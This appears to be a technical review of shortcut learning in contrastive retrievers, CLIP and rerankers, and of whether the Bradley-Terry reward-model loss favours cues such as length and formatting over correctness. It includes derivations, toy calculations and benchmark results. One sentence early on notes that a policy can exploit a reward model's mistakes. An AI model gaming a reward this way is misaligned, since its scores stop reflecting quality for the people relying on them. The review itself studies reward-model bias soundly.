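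The retrievers gave higher scores to the answer sentence alone than to the same sentence followed by the rest of the passage. They also scored a document higher if the answer came at the beginning, if the document repeated the name in the query, or if it spelled that name exactly as the query did. When the query used a short name, the retriever Dragon+ gave higher scores to documents with the same short name than to documents with its longer form, with a test statistic of 16.6 (anything above 1.97 counts as significant).

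In the hardest test, one document had several of these advantages but no answer. For a query about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, it gave the title twice and mentioned the game's mixed reviews. The other document named Ubisoft as the publisher, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of such pairs. A document mostly about something else is arguably a poor search result, so part of this preference may be reasonable. But when Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the first document, the retrievers ranked it above the document with the true answer every time. A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes in a similar way.

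Retrievers favour short texts, while reward models tend to favour long ones, so contrastive training alone can't determine the direction of a length bias. The training data may explain the bias in reward models, since human raters often choose the longer answer. For retrievers, Fayyaz and colleagues suspect the architecture. A retriever has to compress a whole document into one vector, and irrelevant sentences may dilute the part that matters.

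There is direct evidence that training data affects position bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models on synthetic documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end. Training on a balanced mixture reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56–87%. Some models kept part of an earlier preference. This fits a finding, cited by Fayyaz and colleagues, that position bias first appeared during contrastive pretraining and grew with fine-tuning on search data.

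CLIP-style models have a related bias towards the first sentence of a long caption. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), padding the captions hurt SigLIP models considerably more than CLIP models. CLIP is trained to pick the match out of a batch, while SigLIP is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Training on separate pairs evidently did not prevent this bias, although the two families also differ in their training data.

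One of the retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, Contriever, was trained without labelled queries. Its positive pairs were segments of the same document, and its negatives came from other documents. It scored documents that contained the answer lower than similar documents that didn't. Models trained on real queries with labelled passages recognised answers better, and the two Dragon models did best. Contriever's training never required it to distinguish an answer from another passage on the same subject, so the choice of positives and negatives may explain its failure better than the contrastive formula does.

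### CLIP and word order

CLIP often fails to distinguish "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that CLIP chose the right caption for such images 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This looks like feature suppression. Few training batches contain two captions with the same words in a different arrangement, so a network can usually match an image to its caption from the words alone.

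However, CLIP's vectors still contained much of the information about which colour belonged to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors to name the colour of a particular object. On new combinations of colours and objects, the classifiers were right at least 95% of the time for images and 99% for text. The text result is weaker evidence, because a control encoder deliberately trained to ignore which colour belonged to which object still reached 85%, compared with 66% for images. The researchers then trained a single linear transformation of the text vectors, using captions with swapped colours as negatives, and this made CLIP better at matching images with captions.

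Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how CLIP aligns images with text, not in what its encoders represent. The same may be partly true of the fine-tuned CLIP in the number experiment, since Bleeker and colleagues measured matching, and a model that matches poorly may still have the underlying information. A reward model could likewise represent a factual error internally without lowering the score for it.

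CLIP's text encoder seems to preserve spatial relations less well than colours. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared CLIP's text vectors with simple counts of the words in each caption. On the paper's measure of how much a classifier could recover about a spatial relation, CLIP scored 0.040 and the word counts scored 0.359, so the encoder had discarded information about spatial relations that was in the captions. For colours, CLIP did better than the word counts once the researchers removed captions that still contained the old colour word.

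It is harder to say whether the contrastive loss is responsible. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order. It also cites evidence that shuffling words harms BERT less than expected. BERT learned mainly by filling in missing words, so weak use of word order is not unique to contrastive models.

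*SuperCLIP* (2025) blames the contrastive objective more directly. It discusses an experiment in which CLIP models got worse when richer, machine-written captions entirely replaced the original web captions, and concludes that contrastive training makes poor use of detailed text. It proposes adding a classification task. But machine-written captions may differ from web captions in more than their level of detail, so the drop could have other causes.

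### When contrast reduces the reliance on shortcuts

Some evidence also suggests that contrast doesn't always make shortcuts worse. CLIP classifies unusual versions of familiar images, such as drawings, more reliably than supervised networks that do equally well on ordinary photographs. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that the contrastive loss is partly responsible.

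Suppose nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass. A supervised network can identify cows by the grass, as Geirhos and colleagues' classifiers did. A contrastive network has to match each photograph with its own caption rather than the caption of another cow. Grass looks much the same in every photograph, so it helps little with this task, and the network has to represent how cows differ from one another.

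In their linear model there are two classes, labelled $1$ and $-1$. The animal feature $z_a$ has variance $\sigma^2$ within each class, and the background feature $z_b$ indicates the right class with probability $p$ during training. The similarity between an image and the prompt for class $y$ is then approximately

$$
(1+\sigma^2)\,y\,z_a + (2p-1)\,y\,z_b
$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background has a weight of at most 1. When backgrounds stop predicting the class, the contrastive model is right at least 81% of the time, close to the best possible 85%, while the supervised model is right at most two thirds of the time.

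Experiments with trained networks supported this account. Removing the comparisons between members of the same class made the networks less robust, the opposite of what we would expect if contrast only encouraged shortcuts. But the benefit was weaker when detailed captions were reduced to class names. Reward models may not get this benefit, because a preference label is more like a class name than a detailed caption. It records which answer was preferred but not why.

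Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and less common surroundings. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. Across all the photographs, a CLIP model's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower in the less common surroundings, compared with 10 points lower for a supervised network of the same size. This comparison is biased against CLIP because the researchers chose the animals and backgrounds by looking for CLIP's failures.

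Their other experiment is fairer and resembles the one that would separate the strong and weak hypotheses. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with either the contrastive loss or ordinary supervised training, using pictures in which each class had a particular background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, the contrastive version was not noticeably more robust, even when its captions named the background colour. It was not clearly worse either, although the strong hypothesis predicts that it would be.

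Wang and colleagues also proved that a contrastive model can rely heavily on the background. Their linear model is almost the same as that of Xue and colleagues, but its background signal is stronger. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, their theorem applies when the background signal is at least one and a half times as strong as the animal signal. The two proofs suggest that the same loss can favour either feature, depending on how prominent each is in the data.

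The type of shortcut matters too. According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP resists misleading visual correlations better than linear classifiers do, but copes much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing inside images. Writing in an image often repeats words in its caption, so it can help CLIP match the two in the same way as Bleeker and colleagues' numbers.

### Rerankers trained with and without a contrastive loss

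Rerankers resemble reward models more closely than CLIP or dense retrievers do. A search system uses a reranker to improve the order of the retriever's top results. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, takes the query and one document together and returns a single score, as a reward model does with a prompt and an answer.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning*, trained rerankers of several sizes in two ways on the same queries and documents. Contrastive training used InfoNCE, with one relevant document per query and several that a retriever had ranked highly but nobody had marked as relevant. In distillation, the reranker learned to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigned to the same documents. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. "Other datasets" is the average score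 on 13 collections that the rerankers had not trained on.

| Parameters in the reranker | Training dataset, contrastive | Training dataset, distilled | Other datasets, contrastive | Other datasets, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 42.1 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.5 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 43.9 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| 7 billion | 44.8 | 44.7 | 56.5 | 55.8 |

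The teacher was the contrastively trained model with 7 billion parameters. Distilling it into smaller models usually helped a little, but distilling it into a model of its own size did not. The gains therefore seem to come more from having a larger teacher than from avoiding the contrastive loss.

This is weak evidence about shortcuts either way. Xu and colleagues measured how well the models ranked documents, not whether they relied on length or literal matches, and the teacher could have passed on its own shortcuts. Distillation also compares documents, since it turns the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to one. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, only the gaps between scores matter.

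In another experiment, with a broader mix of training data, contrastive training eventually overtook distillation on the kinds of data used in training, but distillation stayed ahead on unfamiliar datasets. This could be because contrastive training picked up more cues peculiar to its own data. But distillation also gives the smaller model the teacher's estimate of how relevant each document is, rather than just a single correct answer, and that extra information could produce the same pattern.

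## Is the usual reward-model loss a contrastive loss?

SimCLR, CLIP and many rerankers use the InfoNCE loss, while most reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss. With one negative, the two losses have the same formula. But the effect of a loss also depends on the training examples and labels, so reward models may not be prone to the same shortcuts.

### From InfoNCE to Bradley-Terry

Start with InfoNCE for one anchor, one positive and one negative. Let the prompt $x$ be the anchor, the chosen answer $y_c$ the positive and the rejected answer $y_r$ the negative, and let the reward $r$ take the place of the similarity divided by the temperature, $s/\tau$. Then

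$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} &= -\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,\,y_c)} + e^{r(x,\,y_r)}} \\
&= -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_c) - r(x,\,y_r))}} \\
&= -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,\,y_c)}$, and the third uses the definition of the sigmoid. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) contains essentially the same derivation for DPO. *LLaVE* (2025) goes in the opposite direction, deriving InfoNCE by extending the Bradley-Terry model from one rejected item to many.

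InfoNCE can use a reward in place of a similarity between two vectors. Van den Oord and colleagues used a simple product of vectors but noted that any positive score could replace $e^{s/\tau}$. A reward model that reads the prompt and the answer together and returns a number $r$ meets this condition, since $e^r$ is always positive.

### Both losses describe a choice

The two formulas agree because they rest on the same model of how the winner is chosen. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) describes InfoNCE as a model of choice in which each candidate has a score plus random noise, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer right tail), the probability that the positive wins is exactly the fraction inside InfoNCE.

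Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the reward-model loss in the same way. They assume that each answer has a true value, and that each judge adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. This gives the Bradley-Terry formula if the biases are independent and Gumbel-distributed, or the slightly different Thurstone model if they are normally distributed.

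Erol and colleagues argue that Gumbel noise is a poor fit for image networks because it has no upper limit, while cosine similarity can't exceed 1. This criticism is less relevant to reward models, whose scores also have no upper limit.

Both losses also appear inside the Plackett-Luce model, which gives the probability of a complete ranking, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*. For three answers, the probability that A comes first, B second and C third is

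$$
P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}}
$$

The first factor is the InfoNCE probability with A as the positive and B and C as negatives. The second factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that B beats C, which InfoNCE omits because it doesn't rank the negatives. When there are only two answers to rank, only the first factor remains, so InfoNCE and the full ranking loss are the same.

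The usual reward-model loss is both a contrastive loss and an ordinary supervised one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and logistic regression is one of the oldest classification methods. Chen and colleagues call standard supervised learning a "contrastive loss" between examples and class labels. If the term is that broad, knowing that a loss is contrastive does little to help us predict whether it will produce shortcuts.

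### What changes when the examples are answers

The table compares SimCLR, as used in the image experiments, with a typical reward model.

| | SimCLR | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a feature a shortcut | The anchor and positive share it, and the negatives lack it | It differs between the two answers and predicts which one was chosen |
| What the candidates have in common | Little, since negatives are other photographs | The prompt, and often much of the content |
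| Reliability of the shortcut | Nearly perfect in the artificial datasets | Partial |
| Negatives per anchor | Up to 16,382 | Usually one |
| Source of the labels | The program that cuts up the photographs | Human or machine judges |
| Output | A vector | One number |
| Starting point | Random weights | A pretrained language model |

Researchers often say that contrastive training favours "view-invariant" features, meaning those that stay the same in two pieces of the same photograph. Reward models have no exact equivalent, since the chosen answer is not a second view of the prompt. They need features that differ between the two answers and help predict which one wins. Length becomes a shortcut only if the longer answer wins more often, and a random number attached to each answer can't become one because it doesn't predict the winner.

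*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) matches the one-negative form of InfoNCE to a preference loss and identifies the definition of negatives as the main difference. The paper's method distorts images, as SimCLR does, but uses a model's answers to the distorted copies as negatives rather than positives.

**What the answers share cancels out.** The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that shifting both scores by the same amount leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that InfoNCE likewise allows all the scores for an anchor to shift together. This matters more for reward models, because two answers to one prompt usually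 have more in common than two random photographs.

A reward model's last step makes this easy to see. As Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) set out in *When Distance Distracts*, the added layer multiplies the internal vector $h$ of each answer by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant. The constant cancels, and the gap is

$$
r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)
$$

Suppose $h$ simply listed features such as correctness and formatting. A pair of correct answers, only one of which had a numbered list, would affect the weight on lists but not the weight on correctness. The size of the difference $h_c - h_r$ also affects how strongly a pair changes the model. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. With answers to different prompts, topic and difficulty would no longer cancel.

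**Judges can share a bias.** SimCLR's labels are correct by construction, because both pieces come from one photograph. Judges can be wrong or disagree, and Sun and colleagues' derivation treats judges' personal biases as random noise with the same distribution for every answer. If every judge instead adds half a point for a numbered list, the Bradley-Terry model will fit the true value plus half a point for answers with one, because the labels don't separate the bonus from the true value. This would happen even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

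The labels also don't show why judges disagree. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises the Bradley-Terry model for assuming that opinions cluster around a single value. The model fits the same scores whether 65% of judges always prefer lists and the rest never do, or each judge prefers lists 65% of the time.

**A reward model outputs a single score, but that score can combine many features.** The model would suppress correctness only if correct and incorrect answers had the same distribution of scores. SimCLR, by contrast, outputs vectors for use in later tasks, so a feature missing from the vectors is unavailable to those tasks.

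Reward models also start from language models that already represent many properties of text. Training must still weight those properties suitably, but it doesn't have to discover all of them. This is an advantage over SimCLR, though the CLIP experiment with added numbers showed that a pretrained model can still come to rely on a new shortcut.

### A cue that is right 65% of the time

The artificial image shortcuts worked almost every time, but cues in preference data are much weaker. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, analysed 2,500 training pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one answer had list-style formatting, judges chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters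 and rejected ones 940, so one could hardly tell them apart by length alone.

Suppose that a cue points to the chosen answer in 65% of pairs and that the reward model uses nothing else. It gives the answer with the cue a lead of $g$ points. Its average loss is

$$
-0.65 \log \sigma(g) - 0.35 \log \sigma(-g)
$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.65$, or $g = 0.62$. The table gives the best lead and the resulting loss for cues of different reliability.

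| How often the cue is right | Best lead, in points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 0.689 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.647 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 |
| 100% | No limit | Approaches 0 |

A model that guesses has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$, and the 65% cue reduces this by less than 7%. If the cue distinguished the answers in only half of the pairs, the average loss over all pairs would be 0.670. A perfect cue could remove almost all of the loss. If the model relied too heavily on the 65% cue, with a lead of 3 points instead of 0.62, its average loss would be 1.10, which is worse than guessing.

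Once SimCLR can extract the random numbers, learning other features would barely reduce its loss. The reward model in this example still has most of its loss left, and it can reduce that loss by learning features that identify the chosen answer in the other 35% of pairs. This suggests that a partial cue such as formatting should suppress other features less completely than the random numbers did.

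But some of the remaining loss may be impossible to remove. If judges were so inconsistent that the best model could predict only 75% of their choices, with the same confidence each time, the loss could fall no lower than 0.562. The 65% cue alone would then provide about a third of the possible improvement. Real preference data can be noisier than that. Singhal trained a standard reward model on human judgements of answers from WebGPT, a question-answering system, and it predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, so a cue that was right in 65% of those pairs would have been more accurate.

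*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides a more extreme case. In its original comparisons, the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of pairs, but human judges preferred the better one only 66.9% of the time. If the judges' errors were mostly random, a reward model trained on their judgements could come close to the lowest possible loss by relying on length alone. Training would then do little to teach it other features, even though length agreed with only about two thirds of the labels.

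A network may not make full use of a better feature even when doing so would reduce the loss further. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times stronger. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce the bias.

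These were ordinary classifiers trained from scratch, so the result supports the weak hypothesis. A pretrained reward model may behave differently, depending on which features its language model already makes easy to extract. Reliability also matters, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available to a network when it agreed with the correct label more often. Length and formatting should therefore be less available than the image shortcuts, other things being equal.

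### One negative and one bit

Having only one negative makes each of a reward model's comparisons easier, so it may not protect the model from shortcuts, even though InfoNCE's best-known failures occurred with large batches. SimCLR with 16,382 negatives has to pick one image from 16,383 candidates. A feature with two equally common values, such as light or dark, would rule out about half of them, so the network would need about 14 independent features of this kind. A reward model chooses between two answers, so one such feature can be enough.

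Information theory gives the same figures. Ryu and colleagues use a known result that InfoNCE with $K$ candidates can register at most $\log_2 K$ bits of difference between positives and negatives, which is almost 14 bits for 16,383 candidates and 1 bit for two. They also prove a tighter limit: if positives and negatives differ by two bits on a standard measure, InfoNCE can register at most 1.93 bits with 64 candidates and 1.19 with four. The same formula gives 0.68 bits for two.

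Van den Oord and colleagues showed that adding negatives doesn't change the ideal scores. It does change how much information a network needs to reach a small loss. Chen and colleagues needed several random bits to suppress other features in SimCLR, whereas one bit would be enough for a reward model if that bit always identified the chosen answer.

That condition is hard to meet because the same rule has to work in pair after pair. Length and formatting don't meet it in the datasets above, but other cues might when developers create answers with known labels instead of asking judges to label them. In RLCD, a dataset that Singhal used, a program generates rejected answers by adding instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt. If these instructions left a consistent trace in the wording, a reward model could learn to detect the trace instead of answer quality. Singhal's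 standard reward model was right on 80% of RLCD pairs, so any trace it learned did not identify the rejected answer in every pair.

### Which predictions carry over

As the image studies predict, reward models with the same loss can rely on different features. Suppose that in every training pair the correct answer is also the longer one. The model adds $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for being longer, so the correct answer always scores $a + b$ higher. A model with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$ has the same loss as one with $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, although the second would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one. This resembles Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1, but it doesn't require unlimited negatives or vectors spread over a sphere. The same ambiguity could arise in a classifier trained on single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't particularly support the strong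 hypothesis.

The severe suppression caused by random numbers carries over to reward models only if they have a similarly reliable cue, or if noise leaves little else to learn from the labels. Proposition 2 doesn't predict that reward-model training will remove features, because it relies on InfoNCE spreading the vectors evenly, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't push a reward model's internal vectors toward an even spread. When both answers share a feature, the loss doesn't directly push the model to learn it or discard it.

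Cancellation is the most plausible way for the loss itself to encourage shortcuts. In a dataset where all answers to easy prompts are correct and all answers to hard prompts are wrong, correctness never differs within a pair, so the Bradley-Terry loss provides no direct training on it. A small preference for length among the judges would still affect the scores. A model trained to predict ratings of the same answers would have to account for the high ratings on easy prompts and the low ones on hard prompts. Learning to recognise correct answers would help, but the model could also take a shortcut and judge the difficulty of the prompt instead.

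## Which differences between two answers move a reward model most?

Whatever two answers share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss, so a reward model learns from their differences, and some differences affect it far more than others. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists one reward model's scores for three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct explanation, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false explanation raised its score by 0.19.

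We can't identify the source of such a preference from a single example. One possible source is the mathematics of training, in which large differences between answers change a network's weights more than small ones do.

### The two factors in an update

Training adjusts the weights in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $g = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$ be the chosen answer's lead. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(g)$ with respect to $g$ is $-(1 - \sigma(g))$, so the chain rule gives

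$$
\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)\, \nabla\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)
$$

The factor $1 - \sigma(g)$ is the prediction error, the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.5 when the scores are tied, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 0.88 when it trails by two.

The other factor describes how the gap between the scores responds to a change in the weights. For the added score layer it is easy to calculate. The gap there is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is just $h_c - h_r$, and the size of the update is

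$$
\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}\| = \big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)\, \|h_c - h_r\|
$$

Xie and colleagues call $\|h_c - h_r\|$ the representation distance and argue that it distorts learning. Suppose a model ranks one pair correctly by two points, and its two internal vectors are 10 units apart. The model ranks another pair wrongly by two points, but those vectors are only 1 unit apart. The first pair produces an update of size 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 and the second produces one of size 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, so the model learns more from the pair it already ranks correctly.

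This formula is exact only for the score layer. For the rest of the network, which produces the vectors, Xie and colleagues prove that the update is at most the prediction error times the distance times a constant, assuming that answers with similar vectors also respond similarly to changes in the weights. This upper bound doesn't rule out a small update from a distant pair, so they also measured the relationship. In Google's gemma-2b-it, distance had a correlation of 0.93 with the size of the full second factor. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at first and 0.93 after some training. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with distance.

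The choice of loss determines only the prediction error in this formula. The other factor depends on how the network computes its score, which can matter a good deal. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) compared reward models that have a score layer with the implicit reward models used in DPO. The implicit ones relied more on superficial cues in the wording, even though the two kinds can share a base model, a dataset and a loss. Liu, Yao and colleagues had found that DPO models outperformed models with a score layer on their own benchmark, so it isn't settled which design is better.

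### Length against correctness

Suppose the internal vector contains just two features, a large but unreliable one (length) and a small but reliable one (correctness). Length differs by 3 units in every pair and favours the chosen answer 60% of the time. Correctness differs by 0.3 units and favours the chosen answer 90% of the time.

If both weights start at zero, every pair is tied and the prediction error is 0.5. The first step on each weight is then proportional to half the average difference between the chosen and the rejected answer:

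$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{length:} &\quad 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 3) = 0.30 \\
\text{correctness:} &\quad 0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.3) = 0.12
\end{aligned}
$$

The weight on length therefore grows 2.5 times as fast as the weight on correctness. The model also multiplies each weight by the size of its feature when it computes a score, so length moves the score by 0.30 × 3 = 0.90, which is 25 times as much as correctness does (0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036).

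With enough training, the order reverses, and correctness moves the score more than length does. If the two cues are independent once we know which answer was chosen, the best model weights each cue by its log-odds, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points for correctness and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for length.

| | Length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference within a pair | 3 | 0.3 |
| How often it favours the chosen answer | 60% | 90% |
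| First step on the weight | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Resulting change in the score gap | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| Points in the fully trained model | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Weight in the fully trained model | 0.14 | 7.3 |

(The two rows on the first step still have to be multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.)

How long the reversal takes depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, after ten steps, length adds about 0.37 points to an answer's score, which is most of its final value, while correctness adds less than 0.04. The model scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one until roughly step 120, when correctness starts to add more than length. The effect of correctness takes about 2,000 steps to come within 10% of its final value.

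Length never adds more than 0.41 points during this process, which is the amount the labels justify. The half-trained model errs because it has not yet learned enough about correctness for correctness to outweigh length.

The factor of 25 depends on plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each weight's step according to the size of recent gradients. Its first steps on the two weights would be about equal, so length would move the score 10 times as much as correctness. In a real network, length and correctness don't each have their own weight, so Adam's rescaling would not separate them as cleanly.

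### The same early lead without pairs

Now suppose that we break up the pairs and train on single answers, calling each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad. The model estimates the probability that an answer is good as $\sigma(r)$, and ordinary logistic regression minimises $-\log \sigma(r)$ for good answers and $-\log(1 - \sigma(r))$ for bad ones. With all weights at zero, a good answer contributes a gradient of $-\tfrac{1}{2}h_c$ and a bad one contributes $+\tfrac{1}{2}h_r$. Together they give

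$$
-\tfrac{1}{2}(h_c - h_r)
$$

This is exactly the first Bradley-Terry gradient for the pair. The average step per answer is 0.15 for length and 0.06 for correctness. Both are half as large as before because a pair contains two answers, so the ratio is still 2.5 to 1. Large features therefore take an early lead with or without pairwise training. Two nearly identical answers also give a weak signal at the start either way, since their separate gradients almost cancel when both are in the batch. The two methods diverge later, once the prediction errors on the good and the bad answer are no longer equal.

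Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, observed this kind of early lead in a language model. They used DPO to train the final layer of Llama-2-7B to say whether it would make a given statement. Each behaviour, such as agreeableness, had 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that didn't. The loss fell faster for behaviours where the model's internal vectors for the two sets were further apart.

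Im and Li also analysed how a model learns several behaviours together. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the average vectors of fitting and non-fitting statements for behaviour $i$, and let $\bar{b}$ be the average of $b_i$ over all behaviours. The first update is proportional to $\bar{b}$, and it improves behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\bar{b} \cdot b_i$. A behaviour with a large difference therefore contributes more to the shared update and improves more from it. When Im and Li trained pairs of behaviours together, the one with the higher $\bar{b} \cdot b_i$ improved faster.

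Although DPO is a pairwise method, the chosen and rejected answers in this experiment were always "Yes" and "No". The model had to learn everything from the statement in the prompt, so it was in effect classifying statements one at a time. The results support the weak hypothesis at least as well as the strong one.

### Giving close pairs more weight

Xie and colleagues propose a modified loss called NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by its representation distance:

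$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NormBT}} = -\frac{\mu}{\|h_c - h_r\|} \log \sigma(g)
$$

$\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, which keeps the typical weight near one as the network changes. If the average distance is 5, a pair with a distance of 1 gets a weight of 5 and a pair with a distance of 10 gets a weight of 0.5. With this weighting, the size of the update in the score layer depends only on the prediction error. The program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving the two vectors apart.

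NormBT was tested on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of prompts that each have one better and one worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better answer the higher score. The Reasoning category, which has 984 pairs of correct and faulty programs and 447 pairs of mathematics solutions, had the smallest representation distances and the weakest gradients of any category. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on 80,000 pairs from either the Unified-Feedback or the Skywork collection.

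| Base model and training data | Reasoning, usual loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Chat-Hard, usual loss | Chat-Hard, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 40.35 | 39.80 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 49.89 | 49.78 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 73.36 | 73.46 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 78.29 | 78.73 |

Reasoning improved in all four settings. NormBT's advantage over the usual loss was clearest on pairs with a small distance. One such pair contained two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor, one correct and the other made faulty by a single letter. The model preferred the faulty program when trained with the usual loss and the correct one when trained with NormBT.

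The size of the gain is less certain. With five random seeds and half the data, the Reasoning score rose by an average of 5.2 ± 2.1 points. Other changes also recovered part of the gain for Gemma on Unified-Feedback. Limiting the size of the whole batch's gradient raised Reasoning from 75.41 to 77.96, and weighting pairs by the difference between their ratings raised it to 78.09. Limiting the batch gradient doesn't change the relative weight of the pairs within a batch, so some of the improvement may have come from more stable training.

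NormBT also assumes that close pairs are worth learning from. Two answers can be close because one contains a subtle error, or because they are near-duplicates and the judge picked one at random. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings, which should have reduced the number of randomly labeled pairs. NormBT could amplify label noise in datasets with more of them.

### Does distance explain the preference for polish?

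Chat-Hard, the category that NormBT barely changed, is RewardBench's closest thing to a test of style bias. Of its 456 pairs, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). In those pairs, the worse answer often looks good but doesn't do what the prompt asked. For the largest group, a weaker model wrote the better answer to the original instruction, and a stronger model wrote the worse answer to a slightly different instruction. A reward model that gives polished answers higher scores will tend to pick the worse one, and after training on Unified-Feedback both models did no better than chance.

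Making the updates more equal didn't raise these scores, as it should have if large surface differences taught the models to favour polish by producing large updates. Changing the training data had a much bigger effect. With the usual loss, replacing Unified-Feedback with Skywork raised Chat-Hard scores by 33 points for Gemma and 28 for Llama, but lowered scores on the ordinary Chat category by 14 and 10 points. The better answer in the Chat category usually comes from the stronger model, so a reward model that had stopped relying on polish could well do worse there.

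This is evidence against representation distance as the main source of these models' style bias, but there are two reasons why it isn't conclusive.

NormBT reweights whole pairs but does not change the features within a pair. In the length and correctness example, every pair has the same distance, $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 3.01$, so NormBT would give every pair a weight of one and length would keep its full advantage over correctness. NormBT would help only if some pairs differed mainly in correctness and others mainly in length. So a flat score on Chat-Hard is compatible with large features being learned first.

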